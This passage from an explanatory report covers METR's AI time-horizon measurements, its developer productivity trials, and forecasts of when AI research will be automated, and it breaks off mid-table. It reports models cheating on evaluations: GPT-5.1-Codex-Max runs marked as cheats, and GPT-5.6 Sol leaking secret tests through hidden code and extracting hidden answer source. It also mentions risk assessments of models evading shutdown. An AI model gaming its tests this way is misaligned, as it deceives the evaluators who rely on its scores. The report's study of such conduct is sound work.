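METR used the trend to judge whether OpenAI's next models might become dangerous. It was mainly concerned that AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with working without AI, or that AI systems could become able to acquire resources and survive on their own while evading shutdown. Because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, METR wanted to cover models that did not exist yet as well as the one it was testing.

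In August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. It concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to pose either risk. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon had grown by about half, which is a little over half a doubling.

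This conclusion covered a certain amount of progress, however long it took, so it did not depend on the doubling time. If progress sped up, the assurance would run out sooner. METR later decided that defining the limit by the resulting capabilities was somewhat circular, so its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessed the following six months instead, which required a rate of progress.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month doubling trends and was statistically compatible with both, so METR did not have to choose one. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had improved over the previous years.

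METR then projected each result forward, adding 60 days of growth in case OpenAI had had a similar model internally for some time. The 97.5th percentile of the projections, which METR treated as a worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk of either kind.

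The worst case is 2.3 doublings above the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes but only 1.2 above the top of the interval, so uncertainty about the current model's horizon matters about as much as the growth rate. The choice of years used to estimate the trend also matters. METR's projection allowed about seven months of growth, including the extra 60 days. At the faster rate of 109 days per doubling, the central estimate would grow to 10.5 hours in that time and the top of the interval to nearly 23 hours. The horizon would exceed the 20-hour bound only if it is currently at the top of its range and the fast trend continues.

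METR also relied on evidence other than the horizon. A tenfold speed-up is very hard to reach because it leaves people almost no time to check the AI's work. If reviewing and correcting its code takes them more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write the code themselves, the speed-up stays below ten even if the AI writes everything instantly. METR had also found that agents did worse in messier settings than on benchmarks, making serious mistakes when running a vending machine or organising a party. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, like GPT-5, failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

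Some of METR's choices could have made the model look weaker than it was. METR marked 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also removing seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours. METR still considered that far from concerning.

A larger problem was that the task suite had few tasks long enough to test the projection. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), most of the tasks used to estimate the time horizon took people eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them. METR calculated that an imaginary agent that matched the best model's result on each task would have had a horizon of only about ten hours. If an OpenAI model had reached the worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes,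 METR might not have been able to measure it with the same tasks.

METR also assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It relied on confidential information from OpenAI to support the 20-hour bound and did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances.

Results from the next few months suggest that METR's worst case was not especially pessimistic. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to 12, as tdko noted. The model had come close to METR's worst case for April about two months early. This doesn't refute the projection, because it covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since changed its tasks. Around the same time, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

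## 2025 to early 2026: trials and forecasting models that link horizon to research speed

A model with a one-hour time horizon can often complete an hour-long task by itself, but the horizon doesn't measure how much faster people work with the model. METR tried to measure this in two trials.

In the first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Some earlier studies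 had counted lines of code or code changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. In this trial, developers defined the issues before the coin flip, so writing more code couldn't make AI look more useful.

The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the labour uplift was about 0.84 (1 / 1.19). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a cut of 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. These errors are a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up, although forecasters later had little other evidence.

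Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of the AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about each project.

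The slowdown may therefore not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code. It is more relevant to AI companies because their researchers also know their own code. However, research code probably doesn't have to meet the standards of a mature public library.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Based on its time horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have succeeded on about a third of two-hour tasks, so it is odd that it didn't save the developers any time. METR suspected that automatic scoring made agents look more useful than they were. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

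The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. This is close to the rate of about 43% predicted for tasks of this length by the curve behind the model's time horizon. But when METR reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of those four also lacked proper documentation.

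METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of the agent's 15 solutions, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original human solutions took 1.3 hours to write, so handing an issue to the agent should have saved time, but the trial's developers did not save any. They had to prompt the AI, wait for it, and work out for themselves what was wrong with its code, whereas METR's reviewers could compare the code with a finished human solution.

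These results also complicate the earlier comparison between contractors and maintainers. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did much worse than expected from maintainers' times, but they had graded the solutions by hand. When solutions were graded by tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as expected from those times. The grading method may therefore explain part of the apparent gap between contractors' and maintainers' times.

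A larger study gave a similar result. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR scaled the AI results to count a 34% approval rate as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did.

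The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises work after getting comments. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The figure of one half is therefore out of date for the models of late 2026.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for the doubling time, because a growing gap would mean that time horizons on automatically scored tasks are growing faster than agents' usefulness. METR's results are weak evidence that it is growing. Scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than under automatic scoring (standard error 5.5), but the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best at their release.

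OpenAI noted in *Separating signal from noise* that tests written for one particular change can also be too strict and reject other valid solutions. But when maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues for METR, they found only one issue on which the tests had rejected valid work.

### The second trial

By the time METR published the maintainers' reviews, it had also repeated the developer trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. In the table, a negative change means developers finished sooner with AI.

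| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, the kind on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

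Reweighting the data doesn't reveal a dramatic speed-up. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, compared with 6% overall. An estimate using deliberately high values came to about 20%. However, reweighting can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

METR nevertheless concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially. This is probably right, and the 19% slowdown is not good evidence about current models. But the conclusion is supported more by what developers told METR than by the measurements, since both new intervals include zero. Two trials, one of them biased, are also far too few to establish how much labour uplift to expect from a given time horizon.

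### From a time horizon to a date

Forecasters have mostly guessed what horizon would be enough to automate coding and estimated when models will reach it, without working out how much each horizon speeds up research. The most detailed forecast of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027. It predicts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

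A simple version of the calculation uses the current 80% time horizon, the 80% horizon required for an automated coder, and a doubling time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 30 minutes in November 2025. If an automated coder requires a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, reaching it would take 13.6 doublings, or 75 months. The automated coder would then arrive in early 2032.

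In this example, lowering only the required horizon, from three years to one, removes 1.6 doublings and moves the date nine months earlier, to May 2031. Keeping the requirement at three years but shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four moves the date 20 months earlier, to May 2030, which is more than twice as large a shift. Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, made both changes in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lowering the requirement because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

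However, a factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty about the required horizon. Kokotajlo had wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

| Required 80% time horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | September 2029 | September 2028 |
| 1 year | May 2031 | November 2029 |
| 3 years | early 2032 | May 2030 |
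| 100 years | mid-2034 | early 2032 |

The starting horizon is also uncertain because it depends on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that, compared with METR's suite, 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check with few resources, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. Suppose the same ratios hold for 80% horizons, and horizons double every 5.5 months. Starting from the internal tasks would then delay the automated coder by about six to nine months, while starting from the easily checked tasks would bring it forward by two years.

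Whether the doubling time stays constant can matter more than any of these numbers. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the original 13.6 doublings take 42 months instead of 75, which moves the date from early 2032 to May 2029. The required horizon hardly matters in this case, since raising it from three years to 100 adds less than six months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the date is late 2037.

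Kokotajlo assumed in his parameters that doublings get easier, so the resulting forecast was earlier than the simple calculation gives. The forecast depends heavily on this assumption. Assuming steady exponential growth instead delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

### The feedback from faster research

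So far the example leaves out any effect of AI on research speed. In the AI Futures Model, AI does more of the coding as it becomes more capable, so researchers can run experiments sooner, up to the limit of their computing power. Their software improves faster, which raises effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it). The time horizon depends on effective compute, so the next doubling arrives sooner.

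The model treats this feedback separately from the assumption that doublings get easier, which doesn't involve faster research.

The AI 2027 timelines model, from April 2025, included the feedback but made it too strong. With the median parameters of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got easier and in September 2028 if they didn't. The newer model predicted one in December 2031. A superhuman coder is somewhat stronger than an automated coder. It is as productive as a company would be if its coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster, and were each copied 30 times.

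AI Futures Project attributed about two years of this delay to weaker feedback. Part of the correction came from fixing a bug that had overstated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The old model also left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled research output, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. But improvements get harder to find, so the doubling would speed up progress only for a while. This complicates the use of an acceleration threshold, because the measured rate of progress could fall back towards normal even though AI was contributing as much as before.

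The forecasters fixed another problem in August 2026. AI Futures Project explained that the model had until then used the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. If AI is already helping, the observed doubling time includes some of the feedback. Adding all the feedback to it counts that part twice, so the predicted date is too early.

### How much research speed does labour uplift buy?

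METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Kwa, makes the feedback easier to see. It has eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and it deliberately doesn't use time horizons. Kwa objected that one parameter, which sets whether horizon doublings get easier, could move the AI Futures Model's automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model's main equation is:

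S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it improves, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

When AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so the labour on each remaining task doubles. At 90% automation it grows tenfold. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which implies a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by much less than labour grows. With α at about 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, doubling the labour makes software improve about 16% faster (2^0.21 is about 1.16), and a tenfold uplift makes it improve about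 60% faster.

Labour uplift would have to reach about 26 to double the speed of software progress on its own, or about 7 with the most favourable values in Kwa's range. An uplift of 1.22, the higher figure from METR's second trial, would speed up software progress by about 4%. The true uplift was probably higher, but it would have had to be far higher for AI assistance to explain why the horizon doubled almost twice as fast after 2024.

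The model predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research around 2032. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, for instance that AI never quite automates everything, but described the parameter values as educated guesses. The model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

Kwa's case for replacing time horizons with more direct measures such as labour uplift is reasonable, but uplift also proved hard to measure. Two weeks later, METR reported the problems with its second developer trial.

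### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Simple extrapolations of the time horizon also went out of date quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case the recent speed-up continued. She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

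METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 undermined Cotra's January forecast. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and it seemed implausible to Cotra that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. That implied a doubling time of at most about 3.6 months from Opus 4.6 onwards, compared with a little under six months in the January forecast.

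Cotra also doubted that time horizons would remain meaningful at such lengths. A team can easily split up a month of software work but can hardly split up the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size. The horizon needed for an automated coder could then be far shorter than a year. Cotra thought relying on this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

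The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates in the same direction. The table shows their median dates for an automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version of their method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the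 automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

This date also depends on an uncertain starting point. Kokotajlo used METR's second trial as a lower bound, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April had estimated their own coding uplift at 4 on average. Starting from 4 instead of 2 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

The forecasters also tried a third method, based on the leading AI company's revenue, and were encouraged when all three gave similar dates. But they had chosen the parameters themselves, and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Comparing AI 2027's predictions with events is a more independent check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%.

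The latest forecasts predict much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in November they all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

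The main reason for the change was METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now corrected the model by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. That date depends heavily on a single estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, and METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

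## January to August 2026: a new task suite changes the rate, then reaches its ceiling

In January 2026, METR changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though METR had not added any new models.

The new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The added tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. METR removed or revised tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass them by cheating. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a person would take.

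The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helps to estimate the horizons of the strongest models more precisely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR has human baselines for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14. The lengths of the other 26 long tasks are estimates.

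### The same models on different tasks

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. It left out the rest because they were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the test software, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. The table compares the old and new horizons of seven models.

| Model | Release | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
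|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

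The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, so the trend line became steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 21 months later, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. The models are the same in both comparisons, so the extra growth comes entirely from how METR measured them.

The new tasks made progress from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 look slower. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 102 days on the old tasks but every 188 days on the new ones, which is close to the long-run average. Anyone who took Opus 4.5 as a sign of acceleration in late 2025 would have found much less acceleration on the new tasks two months later.

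The new doubling time is 21% shorter than the old one, so growth is about 26% faster. Over 1,000 days, the horizon would double 6.05 times at the old rate and 7.65 times at the new one. METR called the new trend 20% more rapid, which roughly matches the fall in the doubling time but slightly understates the gain in speed. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, so growth was about 23% faster.

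A doubling time of 131 days is just inside the interval for the old estimate, which ran from 129 to 211 days. This is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems, because the interval covers the results METR might get from an entirely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It attributes the changed trend to having updated its tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria".

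A few tasks can make a large difference because so few are near the limit of what the best models can do. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that frontier horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and found only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite.

METR also switched from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute, which had a small effect on the results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. The horizon therefore doubled 5.0 times between these models with Vivaria and 5.5 times with Inspect, so the doubling rate was about 10% higher with Inspect. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran on both systems had nearly the same scores on each. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes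 with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

### What a change of tasks does to a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once progress is twice as fast as the long-run trend, and uses the trend since 2024 as the present rate. The acceleration multiplier was 1.8 (196 / 109) on the old tasks and is 2.2 (196 / 89) on the new ones, so the developer would have crossed its threshold because METR changed its task suite.

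The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days after the update, but METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The multiplier changes much less if both rates come from the same tasks. Growth since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as growth since 2023 on the old tasks (doubling times of 109 and 165 days), and 1.48 times as fast on the new ones (89 and 131 days). Comparing the earlier rate on the old tasks with the later rate on the new ones would give 1.9. The two periods overlap, so this isn't a proper test of acceleration, but it suggests that changing the tasks can distort a doubling time a lot while hardly affecting the ratio of two doubling times.

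A developer that changes its tasks should therefore measure its baseline models again, which it can do only if it has kept them. METR depends on other companies to keep models available. It used its old software to test o1-preview and the first version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models.

METR's estimates of AI progress became faster when the task suite changed, although the models were the same as before. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, said the most relevant news was that these estimates "have gotten a lot faster", which readers could easily mistake for a change in AI itself. The new figure might still be closer to the truth, since METR considers the new suite an improvement overall. Nobody can check this, because the full range of tasks that the suite is supposed to represent has not been defined.

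METR's choice of tasks may also affect the rate. In his January note for METR, Kwa explained that the organization mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Such a suite could leave out work on which models are improving slowly, which would make the measured doubling time shorter than the true one for software work in general.

The estimated lengths of the long tasks are another weak point. Kwa did not expect errors in them to affect the long-run trend much, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times on the new tasks, or once every 151 days. If errors in METR's estimates of long tasks had doubled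 Opus 4.5's measured horizon, the true figure would be 5.5 doublings, or one every 179 days.

### Other kinds of task

METR's tasks are nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether the trend holds elsewhere by estimating horizons from the published scores on nine existing benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks have only one overall published score for each model, which isn't enough to fit a curve. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the model's score.

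Horizons varied widely with the type of task. By early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on maths contests, science questions and competitive programming, similar to their horizons on METR's own tasks. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web page, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Part of the reason may be inaccurate mouse clicks, which the developers of OSWorld, one such benchmark, blamed for 75% of the failures they examined. Kwa later estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

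Horizons can also be much longer than METR's. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's observation that, measured on chess, the AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days.

The doubling times were more alike. Software and reasoning benchmarks gave doubling times of two to six months, and computer use improved at a similar pace despite its far shorter horizons. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. This is consistent with METR's finding that computer use lagged by about two years. The horizon on a mock version of AIME, an American maths contest, doubled about every three months, but that of Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months.

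The study supports the general finding that horizons grow exponentially, since METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It gives much less support to any particular rate. Most of the benchmarks had no proper human baselines, and METR warned that the trend is fairly sensitive to the estimated task lengths. Benchmarks also tend to be cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easy to train on. People may also build them mainly for areas where they expect progress soon.

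The domains where AI improves slowly may matter most for AI research. METR expects the date and speed of full automation to depend on how fast AI improves at the last skills it lacks. If AI's task horizon doubles every four months in coding but every 20 months in some other necessary skill, the coding doubling time is little help in predicting when AI can do the whole job.

On some benchmarks a time horizon makes no sense. Models find questions about an hour-long video only slightly harder than questions about a short clip, so there is no length at which they start to fail. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether o1 could do it, even though price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes. Kwa still didn't know why in January 2026.

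WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, is closer to AI research. In one problem, the model has to write a program that learns to recognise shapes hidden among random points. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to time people on the 17 tasks, so he or she instead asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores. Using these estimates, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that the horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8).

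The creator had also guessed the times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' estimates. His guesses were about a third of the models' estimates for the lowest scores and an eighth for the highest. Correcting all the estimates to match this pattern made the horizons three to eight times shorter, which brought them close to METR's, and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. As with the human times for SWE-bench Verified, the error was larger at one end of the scale, so it affected the doubling time as well as the horizons. Neither doubling time is based on timed human work, and both are longer than METR's 131 days (4.3 months), though the differences are within the uncertainty.

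Horizons also depend on whether the model can write out its reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Models normally do this, which makes them more capable and lets people check what they are thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model when it had to answer immediately, and put its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and one hour, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. That is between 1.4 and 4.3 doublings within months if GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, but it could be anywhere from under a minute to about an hour, so a doubling time calculated from these two models would be close to worthless.

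The range is wide because the tests were too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. A reader questioned this assumption, and one of the researchers replied that the original curve wasn't very informative either, because the model had mastered so many of the tasks. Changing the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave typical estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

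### Too few long tasks

METR had the same problem with its own suite. A suite can measure a 50% horizon precisely only if it has plenty of tasks longer than that horizon, most of which the model fails. Without them, the curve can cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks.

TH1.1 was unlikely to last long. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would take about seven months to grow from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 16 hours, reaching that length in June 2026. METR already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for December to February.

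The model responsible was Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 in March. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours, although the longest tasks in the suite take people only about 30 hours. One of those tasks is to fix the software that steers a four-wheeled robot along curved paths when its wheels slip.

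METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If its horizon was 8 hours, the horizon was doubling roughly every four months over that period. If it was 20 hours, the horizon was doubling every five or six weeks, about three times as fast.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals. The interval for Opus 4.6 is slightly narrower than the one Lee reported in April.

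| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
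| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

The 50% horizons suggest rapid progress in early 2026 only because of the two newest Claude models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all have horizons of about six hours. At 80% reliability, even Opus 4.6 has a horizon barely longer than GPT-5.2's and shorter than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

An 80% horizon of three hours is well within the range of the tasks, but it still depends on results near the ceiling because METR derives it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. Kwa has pointed out that doing better on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Success on those tasks flattens the fitted curve, which can then drop below the model's true success rate on shorter ones. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, an unusually large gap that could come partly from the shape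 of the curve. The gap for Mythos Preview is less than sixfold.

In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. It estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR thought it could still use the suite to detect whether a new model was much more capable than the best models known, but considered readings in this range too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation. A doubling time is this kind of extrapolation, since it depends on how far apart the newest models' horizons are.

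In May, METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and as of October it had logged no updates since May. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every notable model, so it may not have tried to measure these models. Even so, a developer using METR's time horizons to check its own rate of progress would have had almost no new data between May and October.

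### Models that cheat

METR tested one more model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

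In its June report, METR (2026) gave the model's 50% horizon under each way of scoring these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
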